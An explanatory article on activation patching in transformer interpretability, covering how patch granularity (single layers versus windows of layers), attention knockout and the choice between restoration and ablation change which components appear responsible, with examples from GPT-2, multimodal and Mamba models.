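# How the granularity of activation patching changes which components appear responsible

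## What activation patching is and which choices it leaves open

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replaces some of its activations with the saved ones, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, and some reserve one of these names for a particular variant.

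A small classifier can show that an activation contains a fact, but the network may never use that fact. Activation patching tests whether it does by changing the activation and observing the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore presents patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". How definitive those claims are depends on the researcher's choices. One of these, how much to replace at once, can change which component appears responsible.

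*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which itself affects the disease. In the paper's adaptation, the network's input corresponds to the drug, its output to the health outcome, and the component under study to the aspirin.

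### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and a stack of layers then updates it.

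The update is an addition. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both take the current vector as input, compute something from it and add the result back in. If h is the vector at one token, a the output of the attention block and m the output of the MLP block, then

h after the layer = h before the layer + a + m.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. The attention output is itself a sum of the outputs of several attention heads that work in parallel.

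A head moves information between tokens. For each token, it gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then copies in a mixture of their information according to those weights. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight. An MLP block works inside the stream of a single token. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), once a head has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, an MLP block can combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of the evidence concerns two models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each.

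Patching is possible because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, which lets a researcher replace one term and leave the others unchanged. The later layers still receive those other terms and respond nonlinearly to the total, so the effect of replacing one term can depend on what the others are.

### A patching experiment, step by step

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain the procedure using an example with two landmarks. The procedure requires three runs of the model.

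1. In the clean run the model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run it gets "The Colosseum is in", and the answer becomes "Rome".
3. In the patched run it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but when the computation reaches the component under test, the researcher overwrites that component's output with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. All later components then compute as usual from the altered stream.

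If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the patched component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones influence the output.

The two prompts are deliberately alike: both are unfinished English statements about where a landmark is. Activations that deal with these shared facts hardly differ between the runs, so copying them across does little. Patching can only find components that handle the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of replacing the English Colosseum prompt with an Italian one. The landmark is then the same in both runs, and the experiment locates where the model represents the language of the text.

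To put a number on the effect, researchers often use the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The normalised effect is the part of the gap that the patch closes:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 3/6 = 0.5.

"Paris" is about 20 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean model, "Rome" is about 20 times as likely as "Paris" in the corrupted model, and the two are equally likely in the patched model. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean preference, and 0 means it had no effect. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched value of −4 would give −0.17, which suggests that the component pushes the model away from the right answer.

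In this example, a score of 0.5 could arise in two ways. The patch might have brought in half of what makes the model favour "Paris", or it might have brought in nothing about Paris and only damaged whatever favoured "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately.

In all the experiments that follow, S is the set of components that the researcher patches, and Y(S) is the output measure in the resulting run. Y(∅) is its value in the run without any patch. In the example, Y(∅) = −3 and Y({X}) = 0 for the patched component X. If S contained every component, Y(S) would be 3, because the patched run would reproduce the clean one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention for patches in the opposite direction.

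There are two directions:

- Restoration (or denoising) puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour comes back.
- Ablation overwrites an activation in the clean run, with its value from the corrupted run (noising), an average over many prompts or zero, to see whether the behaviour breaks.

The landmark example is a restoration. In an ablation, the unpatched run is the clean one, so Y(∅) would be 3, and the effect is the drop Y(∅) − Y(S) instead of the gain Y(S) − Y(∅). With these signs, a positive effect in either case means that the component helps.

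### The two test cases

Two behaviours of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, recur throughout this literature. One is factual recall, in which the model completes prompts like the two above. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied it in GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") instead of naming another landmark, and they measured the probability of the right answer. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

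Meng and colleagues also patched attention and MLP outputs separately, sometimes in several adjacent layers at once, and concluded that the model recalls facts in the MLP blocks of its middle layers while it processes the last token of the subject. The 8.7 points alone could not support this conclusion, because the residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that the embedding and all layers up to that point have written at that token. The result narrows down the token position but gives little evidence about which layer or kind of block was responsible.

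The other test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task can be solved by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small assigns the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these into seven classes. One class is the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.

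| Class of heads | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token just after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route: at the second "John", attend to the token that the previous-token heads marked |
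| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, pick up this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

The rows of the table roughly follow the flow of information from top to bottom. The first three classes detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads pass that information to the end of the sentence, and the name movers use it to produce the answer. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages from sentences that have three unrelated names and therefore no indirect object to find. The circuit's 26 heads still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

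No one fully knows the true mechanism in a language model of this kind. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider the IOI circuit the closest available approximation to it in a realistic model, because Wang and colleagues worked the circuit out by hand and also removed heads in groups, a step later studies often skip. This makes the circuit the natural baseline for judging what a different way of patching would have found or missed.

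### What the researcher has to choose

Granularity is how much a single patch replaces, and it involves five choices. A patch can cover one layer or a window of adjacent layers. It can cover one component or a group, such as all name movers. The unit can be the residual stream at some layer, an entire attention or MLP block, one head, one neuron, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the activations found by a separate training procedure. The patch can apply at one token position or at all of them. Finally, it can change a component's output for everything downstream or only along its connection to one later component, which is called path patching.

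Counting each token position separately affects how localised a finding appears. The IOI circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Most of these heads matter at only one position, so Wang and colleagues instead count pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of those pairs.

The choice between patching a component and patching a connection matters when component patches can't distinguish two mechanisms. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such mechanisms. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching either A or B changes the output in both cases. Only a patch restricted to the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them.

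The number of runs required influences what researchers choose to patch. Testing the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt. Testing all pairs of heads would take 10,296, and testing all possible groups would take more than 10^43. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches on the residual stream, moving to finer units where those patches have an effect, and using path patching last. This is a sensible way to save compute, but researchers may never examine a component whose influence doesn't show up in the coarse patches.

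Three further choices interact with granularity. The first is whether to restore or ablate components. If two components are redundant, restoring either one can be enough to recover the behaviour, while ablating only one may change nothing. The second is the replacement value, which in an ablation can be an activation from a corrupted prompt, an average activation or zero. When the experiment uses a corrupted prompt, the prompt's wording determines which information the experiment can trace. The third is the metric, such as the logit difference or the probability of the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda varied the corruption and the metric while patching single heads on the IOI task, different sets of heads crossed their detection threshold.

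### When responsibility is a fact about the model

A patching result is normally reproducible. Vig and colleagues point out that studying networks avoids the basic difficulty of causal inference in medicine, where no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt under any intervention and get the exact outcome each time. So when two patching studies of the same model reach different conclusions about a component, the reason need not be noise or a missing counterfactual. The researchers may have asked different questions, and both conclusions may be right.

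Each patching measurement is a fact about the model that anyone with the model can check. An example is "with all other components in their clean state, overwriting head X with its value from this corrupted prompt lowers the logit difference by 0.8". The shorter claim "head X is responsible" omits the state of the other components, the patching direction, the replacement value, the prompts and the metric. It is a fact about the model only if changing these would not change the conclusion.

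For the state of the other components this can be written down exactly. The effect of X when the set S is already patched is

Y(S ∪ {X}) − Y(S).

If this comes out the same for every S, X has a contribution of its own, which is the same whether a researcher patches X alone, in a window or as part of a group. If it varies with S, the measured effect depends on both X and its surroundings, and the choice of patch determines which surroundings. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the usual ablation score for a single component includes both the effect that runs through the component alone and its interaction with the rest of the model. The interaction can be zero, but researchers can't tell from the score whether it is.

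Wang and colleagues removed the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time and found that the model still did well on the IOI task unless the missing block was the first. When they removed all eleven later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task. Two explanations fit these results. Each later block may contribute a little, about 0.3 out of a total logit difference of 3.56, so that losing one does little harm but losing all eleven removes the whole difference. Or several blocks may do the same job, so that each is dispensable as long as the others remain. Single removals measure a block's contribution fairly under the first explanation but understate it under the second, where the effect of removing a block depends on which others are still in place. Telling the two apart would require removing intermediate numbers of blocks.

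Null results are easy to overinterpret for the same reason. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere in the model. That follows only if patching the component could have changed the output on its own. If the component holds only half of the information the answer requires, patching it may not change the output, because the other half is still corrupted.

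It is unrealistic to expect a component in a real model to have exactly the same effect for every S, and with more than 10^43 groups of heads, no one could check. Most claims of responsibility require only that a component helps rather than hurts, that it matters more than most others, or that it belongs in the circuit. Such a claim can remain true even when the size of the effect changes from one patch to the next, as long as the effect's sign, its rank, or its position above the threshold stays the same.

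## Patching one layer or several adjacent layers

Meng and colleagues based their conclusion that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP blocks on patches that restored ten layers at a time. Restoring a single MLP block had almost no effect. Patching several layers measures something different from patching one, and the way researchers plot multi-layer patches can make the responsible region look wider or narrower than it is, or misplace its centre.

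### Causal tracing and its patch sizes

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a restoration experiment with the usual three runs, except that it adds noise to the subject's tokens instead of using a second prompt. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, and they drew it ten times per prompt. It lowered the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third run, the subject stays noisy and the researcher restores the clean value at one token and layer. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of the gains in probability. Meng and colleagues made three such maps, for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs.

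Each point in the residual-stream map shows the effect of restoring a single state, while each point in the MLP and attention maps shows the effect of restoring a window of ten blocks. In these two maps, the value at layer l comes from restoring layers l − 4 to l + 5, or fewer near the ends of the network. Meng and colleagues explain in an appendix that single MLP or attention outputs had "generally negligible effects", which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over several layers.

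With windows of ten layers, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs there raised it by 1.6. The MLP peak was for the window centred on layer 17, which covers layers 13 to 22. Restoring attention outputs had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt, where the window centred on layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%.

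### Why one block's output restores so little

Restoring one residual-stream state at the subject's last token gained 8.7 points, so it may seem odd that restoring one MLP output gained almost nothing. The explanation is that the residual stream is a running sum. Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, so after layer 15 the stream at a token has 33 terms: the token's initial vector, 16 attention outputs and 16 MLP outputs. Restoring the stream replaces all 33. Restoring the MLP output of layer 15 replaces one:

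patched stream = corrupted stream + (clean MLP output − corrupted MLP output).

The other 32 terms keep their noisy values. If the MLP blocks of ten layers each write a small part of what the model later uses to answer "Seattle", restoring one block's output doesn't compensate for the noise in the other nine.

Restoring the residual-stream state at a token also gives the later MLP blocks there a clean input, so their outputs are mostly clean even though they aren't patched. Some noise remains because attention can still bring it in from the subject's earlier tokens. After a single MLP patch, by contrast, the later blocks still receive mostly noise.

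The window of ten layers falls between these two cases, since it replaces ten terms of the sum. The researcher overwrites the blocks' outputs, so each block contributes what it did in the clean run, even if its input is noisy. A positive result is less precise than one from a single layer because it applies to all ten layers as a group, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's 48.

This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that the middle MLP blocks accumulate information about the subject together, and that no single middle layer has a special role. Readers who take the peak at layer 17 as the place where the model stores a fact are claiming more than Meng and colleagues did.

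### Joint patches compared with summed single patches

If the effects of the layers in a window are additive, patching them together should have an effect equal to the sum of their individual effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, for which the model assigns the right answer an average probability of 49%. They used the same noise and probability measure as Meng and colleagues, and patched MLP outputs at the subject's last token.

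For each layer they computed two numbers. One is the effect of restoring all layers in the window W around it at once:

Y(W) − Y(∅).

The other is the sum of the effects of restoring each of those layers alone:

sum over all layers i in W of [Y({i}) − Y(∅)].

With a window of 5, for example, the sum for layer 4 is the total of the effects of patching layers 2 to 6 one at a time. If the layers contributed independently, this sum would equal the effect of patching them together. The peak effect of joint patching was 1.40 times the peak sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for windows of 5 and 1.59 times for windows of 10. Zhang and Nanda compared peaks only in the middle layers, because the first MLP block of GPT-2 has a large effect on almost any task. Single-layer patching gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

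The peak of the summed single-layer effects was 71%, 57% and 63% as high as the joint peak for the three window sizes, so simple addition accounts for more than half of the joint peak's height in each case. Patching in windows made a weak concentration in the middle layers look much stronger, but did not create it. The ratio also doesn't change steadily with window width, so a reader can't apply a simple correction factor to a published window plot.

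Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that a joint patch keeps corrupted information from flowing within the window. If only the MLP block of layer 15 is restored, the MLP blocks of layers 16 to 19 still receive a noisy residual stream and add outputs affected by that noise. A joint patch overwrites those outputs as well. The second is that the layers together perform a step that none can perform alone, such as a large boost to the logit of the right answer. This could happen if an attention head in a later layer copied the city's name only once enough evidence for it had built up at the subject's last token.

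Which layers are responsible depends on which explanation is correct. If the joint patch mainly keeps noise out, one layer may produce most of the effect, and restoring its neighbours only stops their noise from disrupting it. If the layers work together, they share the responsibility. Comparing a window's effect with the sum of its layers' individual effects cannot distinguish the two cases, because the joint effect would exceed the sum in both. A researcher could help distinguish them by restoring one layer while setting its neighbours to a neutral value, such as their average output over many prompts. If restoring that layer then had a large effect, noise from the neighbours would be the more likely explanation.

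Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, and patching windows only when single layers have small effects. Meng and colleagues' experiment meets that condition. Zhang and Nanda also recommend attributing the result to the whole window rather than to the layer at which it is plotted.

### How a window changes the shape of the plot

Windows distort a plot even when the layers don't interact. Suppose that only layer 20 matters, and that restoring its MLP output gains 3 points. Windows that run from l − 4 to l + 5 include layer 20 for every l from 15 to 24, so the plot shows a gain of 3 points at those ten layers and zero elsewhere. In general, a single causal layer produces a plateau as wide as the window the researcher chose.

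The peak can also appear at a layer that contributes nothing. Suppose layers 15 and 20 each contribute 3 points and the other layers contribute nothing.

| Plotted layer | Causal layers inside the window | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 | 15 | 3 points |
| 15 to 19 | 15 and 20 | 6 points |
| 20 to 24 | 20 | 3 points |

The highest part of the plot is centred on layer 17, although restoring layer 17 alone would have no effect. Meng and colleagues' MLP curve also peaks at layer 17. The position of that peak is consistent with their curve having arisen in this way, but is not evidence that it did.

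When the layers are independent, the steps in the curve still reveal the causal layers. Moving the window from l to l + 1 adds layer l + 6 and drops layer l − 4. If e(i) is the effect of layer i alone and E(l) the effect of the window plotted at l, then

E(l + 1) − E(l) = e(l + 6) − e(l − 4).

In the example with one causal layer, the curve rises between 14 and 15, when layer 20 enters the window, and falls between 24 and 25, when layer 20 leaves it. When layers interact, these changes no longer reveal single-layer effects, because the effect of adding a layer depends on which others the window already contains. Zhang and Nanda's ratios show that interactions in GPT-2 XL are large enough to matter, so a researcher who wants the single-layer effects has to measure them directly.

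### How the probability scale creates a gap

Part of the difference between joint and summed effects can come from the measure and not from the layers. Suppose that the right answer has only one competitor and that z is the logit difference between them. The probability of the right answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This function is flat when z is very low or very high and steep in between. Suppose z is −4 in the corrupted run and each of five layers adds exactly 1 to it when restored.

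| Restored layers | Logit difference | Probability | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 | – |
| Any one | −3 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| All five | 1 | 0.731 | 0.713 |

The five single-layer gains in probability add up to 0.147, and the joint gain is almost five times as large. The layers don't interact, since each adds 1 to the logit and together they add 5. The joint gain is larger because the first unit of logit hardly changes the probability, while later units change it much more.

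The distortion can also make the same five layers seem to achieve less together than separately. If z starts at −1, restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.231, and five such gains add up to 1.155, which is more than a probability can gain. Restoring all five together again raises it by 0.713.

Meng and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters in practice. Their best MLP window raised the probability from 8.5% to 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. If each of the ten layers had added the same amount to the logit difference, the gains from patching them one at a time would sum to about 5.1 points, making the joint gain about 1.27 times that sum. Zhang and Nanda measured a ratio of 1.59 for windows of that size, on other prompts. The estimate is crude because individual prompts differ widely from the average and the curve bends more for some than for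 others.

Better evidence suggests that the probability scale is not the whole cause. Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison using the logit difference as the measure, and using another landmark's name instead of noise. Across the combinations of window size, measure and corruption, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum. The logit difference doesn't pass through the curve above, so any gap that remains with that measure must come from nonlinear processing inside the network.

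### When the width that works changes

Researchers often choose the window by widening it until an effect appears. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) found a case where widening didn't help. They studied LLaVA-7B, a language model that also accepts images and turns each image into 576 visual tokens. A typical input was a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?"

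At first they followed Meng and colleagues and added noise to the visual tokens and to the words "this building". Restoring ten layers of MLP or attention blocks at once then recovered nothing. Next they left the photograph intact and replaced "this building" with another name, such as "Taj Mahal", so the model could answer without the image. With this change, restoring single MLP blocks in about the first four layers had a clear effect in their example questions. Restoring three layers at once gave consistent results across all questions.

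With the same model and questions, restoring 10 adjacent layers had no visible effect under one corruption, while restoring a single layer was enough to show an effect under the other. Finding no effect with a wide window is therefore weak evidence that no layer matters. Basu and colleagues suggest that adding noise to hundreds of tokens does too much damage for a local restoration to repair.

Basu and colleagues needed a window of at least 5 layers to see an effect in a text-only LLaMA model with the same size and language backbone, where the responsible MLP blocks were in layers 4 to 7. Questions that combine an image with a condition in the text, such as a film by "this director" from a given year, needed at least 6. They conclude from these minimum widths that the multimodal model uses less of its stored knowledge for a simple visual question and more when there are two conditions to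 meet.

That conclusion is hard to support with widths alone, since the minimum width changed so much with the corruption. One layer may also have been enough in the modified experiment because the photograph is intact even in the corrupted run. Restoring an early block at the words "this building" may only redirect the model to the photograph, which still contains everything else the answer requires. In the text-only model, the restored blocks must bring back the building's identity, a bigger repair that could need more layers even if both models store facts in the same way.

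A window can cover several tokens as well as several layers. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of sums such as a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, where the model has to give c without writing down intermediate results. They patched in the ablation direction, copying residual-stream values from a prompt with one changed number into the clean run. Patching one layer at one token had only marginal effects, so they patched two adjacent layers at two adjacent tokens together.

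With these patches, the effects were concentrated at the end of each step of the sum and moved to deeper layers from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues took this diagonal pattern as a sign that the model calculates step by step. The patches blur the plot slightly, because a single decisive state would appear as a 2 × 2 block, one layer and one token too wide. But each step of the sum is six tokens long, so neighbouring steps remain distinguishable. Lin and colleagues compared several patch sizes and found broadly the same flow of information. They stopped at 2 × 2 because they expected larger patches to inflate the result, as Zhang and Nanda had warned.

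In a 24-layer model initialized from GPT-2's pretrained weights, 1 × 1 patches already had a noticeable effect. The smallest patch that works therefore depends partly on the model and training run, even for the same type of task.

### Blocking attention over a window

Researchers also use windows of adjacent layers when they remove a connection between two tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout for this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the model produces "Apple" at the last token. Information about the subject, Beats Music, can reach that token only through attention. To block it at a given layer, researchers set the attention scores from the last token to the subject's tokens to minus infinity in every head, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero.

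Geva and colleagues blocked 9 adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 layers in GPT-J. They tested about 1,200 facts per model and measured the percentage drop in the answer's probability. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

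Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in one layer often has little effect because the information stays in the subject's residual stream across layers. If the heads in layer 30 can't read it, those in layer 29 or 31 may still do so. Suppose any one of m adjacent layers is enough to copy the information to the last token. Blocking k consecutive layers then has an effect only if they include all m, which happens at k − m + 1 positions of the blocked window when k ≥ m.

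| Width of the block | Positions with an effect if m = 1 | Positions with an effect if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 21 | 21 | 17 |

If five adjacent layers are interchangeable, patching blocks of 3 layers has no effect. Patching blocks of 5 produces a sharp spike that looks like one critical layer, and patching blocks of 21 produces an effect across much of the network. Wider blocks prevent the interchangeable layers from bypassing the patch, but they make the effect harder to locate. Layers in real models will rarely be perfectly interchangeable, so patching a narrow block will usually cause a small drop instead of none.

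The size of the drop depends on which tokens are blocked as well as on the number of layers. Blocking some tokens makes the last token attend more to the others, because its attention weights must still sum to 1. Geva and colleagues noticed that the first token of the prompt matters a great deal, whatever word it is. When they left that token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but the order of relation and subject did not change.

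### What stays the same when the width varies

Several groups have repeated attention knockout with windows of different numbers of adjacent layers. Within each model, information reached the last token in the same order and at about the same depth for every window width. The width did affect the size and sharpness of the drop, and the layers where it seemed to begin and end.

Geva and colleagues tried widths of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21. In both models, cutting off the relation had its effect in earlier layers than cutting off the subject at every width except one layer in GPT-2 XL, where cutting off the relation had no noticeable effect. The drops grew as the block widened. A researcher who had tried only a width of one in GPT-2 XL would have concluded that the last token doesn't need to attend directly to the relation. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over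 several layers, which fits the bypass account.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Mamba models, which are not transformers. Mamba models pass information between tokens through a running state, but the influence of one token on another can be written as a weight, which the researcher can set to zero. Across block widths from 1 to 15 layers, subject information consistently reached the last token in the late-middle layers. Narrow blocks produced short, sharp drops, and wide blocks produced larger, smoother ones.

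The Mamba models did not show the same order of relation and subject as GPT-2. Blocking the relation mattered mainly in the later layers of the Mamba models, but in the early layers of GPT-2. Stability across widths is therefore a reason to trust a finding about one model, but it is little evidence that other models work the same way.

Endy and colleagues also found that the smallest Mamba models behaved more like the larger ones with narrower blocks. Their standard width was 9 layers, which is 37.5% of the network in the smallest models. The apparent effect of model size was therefore at least partly an effect of blocking a larger share of the layers.

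They plot each result at the first layer of the block, whereas Geva and colleagues plot it at the centre. For a block of 9 layers, the same result therefore appears four layers earlier than it would in Geva and colleagues' plots, a shift of a sixth of the depth of a 24-layer model. Widening the block moves the plotted effect further towards the early layers, even if the responsible layer stays the same.

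Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, give the most detailed account of how to choose a width. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that answers questions about videos with sound, and found that information from the picture and sound flows first into the question's tokens and then to the last token. On questions about who is speaking, they compared widths of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in the 36-layer version. Widths of 1 and 3 gave shallow, noisy drops, which they attribute to bypassing. A width of 11 spread the drop over a much larger range and hid the recovery point, the depth after which blocking the question no longer causes a drop because the last token already contains the necessary information.

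The width of the block can account for the missing recovery point. Suppose the layers are numbered 0 to 35 and layer 30 is the last one that has to read the question. A block of 7 layers contains layer 30 as long as its centre is at 33 or below, so the plot recovers at 34. With a block of 9, it recovers only at 35, the last layer. A block of 11 still contains layer 30 when it is centred on 35, so the plot ends before any recovery. Suharitdamrong and colleagues observed the same progression. The recovery was visible at a width of 7, began to merge into the drop at 9, and was gone at 11.

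They chose blocks of 7 layers for all their models, partly because their larger version has only 28 layers and a block of 9 would cover too much of it. But 7 layers out of 28 is 25%, the same share as 9 out of 36. Their plots for the larger version are therefore as blurred as the ones they rejected for the smaller if blurring depends on the share of the network patched, but not if it depends on the number of layers. The published sweeps don't show which of these matters.

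| Study | Model | Layers | Width used | Share of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (restoration) | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 9 | 19% |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-J | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| Endy and colleagues | Smallest Mamba | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 7 | 25% |

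Most of these widths are close to a fifth of the network. Such studies can therefore locate where something happens only to within about a fifth of the network's depth, and differences of two or three layers between their results mean little.

Narrower blocks can also work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave multimodal models an image and a text that supported different answers, plus an instruction about which to follow. They blocked only 3 layers at a time. Cutting the flow of information from the image or text to the instruction's tokens had a strong effect, while cutting the direct flow to the answer had almost none. They report that the pattern holds across different block widths.

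A null result with 3 layers would be weak evidence on its own, because neighbouring layers could have carried the information. Zhang and colleagues also blocked the direct flow across the deep layers at once, and the models still followed the instruction about as often as before. When they blocked the flow from the instruction's tokens to the answer across the same layers, the models followed the instruction far less often.

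Suharitdamrong and colleagues ran a similar check on their recovery points. They removed the picture and sound tokens from layer 26 onwards and the question's tokens, except the answer options, from layer 29 onwards. Accuracy on 1,047 questions from another video benchmark went from 45.75% to 46.23%. Because the tokens stayed removed through the final layer, no later layer could read them, so the model's accuracy did not depend on them after these depths.

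## Restoring a component versus ablating it

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run, while attention knockout removes connections from a clean run. A component can have a large effect in one kind of experiment and almost none in the other, even with the same model, prompts and output measure. The choice between restoring and ablating therefore affects which components appear responsible, whatever the size of the patch.

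### What each direction measures

Comparing restoration and ablation of a component X involves four runs, each with an output measure Y(x, r). Here x is 1 if X has its clean activation and 0 if it has its corrupted one, and r is 1 if the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one.

| | Rest of the model clean | Rest of the model corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| X clean | Y(1, 1), the clean run | Y(1, 0), X restored |
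| X corrupted | Y(0, 1), X ablated | Y(0, 0), the corrupted run |

Later components that read from X recompute their outputs in every run. The two effects are

restoration effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0),

ablation effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1).

Restoring a component X and ablating it both compare a clean X with a corrupted X. They differ only in the rest of the model, which starts out corrupted when X is restored and clean when X is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as a difference between sufficiency and necessity. If restoring X brings the behaviour back, X's clean activation is sufficient to restore it in a corrupted context. If ablating X breaks the behaviour, that activation is necessary to maintain it in a clean context. They warn that neither result implies the other.

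Researchers often blur this distinction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses ablation by default and describes restoration as "the symmetric choice". *HydraHead* (2026) treats a component as dispensable if ablating it causes a negligible change.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to explain why the directions aren't symmetric. In each, component C reads from A and B, and only C connects directly to the output. C needs both inputs in the AND circuit, while either is enough in the OR circuit. In the table, 1 stands for the clean state and 0 for the corrupted one.

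| A | B | Run | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | A ablated, or B restored | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | B ablated, or A restored | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Corrupted | 0 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, ablating A changes C from 1 to 0, but restoring A leaves C at 0 because B is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, restoring A changes C from 0 to 1, but ablating A leaves C at 1 because B is still 1. A researcher who restores single components in the AND circuit, or ablates them in the OR circuit, finds only C. By the criterion in *HydraHead*, both A and B would be dispensable in the OR circuit, although the model needs at least one of them.

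Ablating A and restoring B produce the same run here. The measured effects differ because the researcher compares the ablation with the clean run and the restoration with the corrupted run.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding (initial vector) of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

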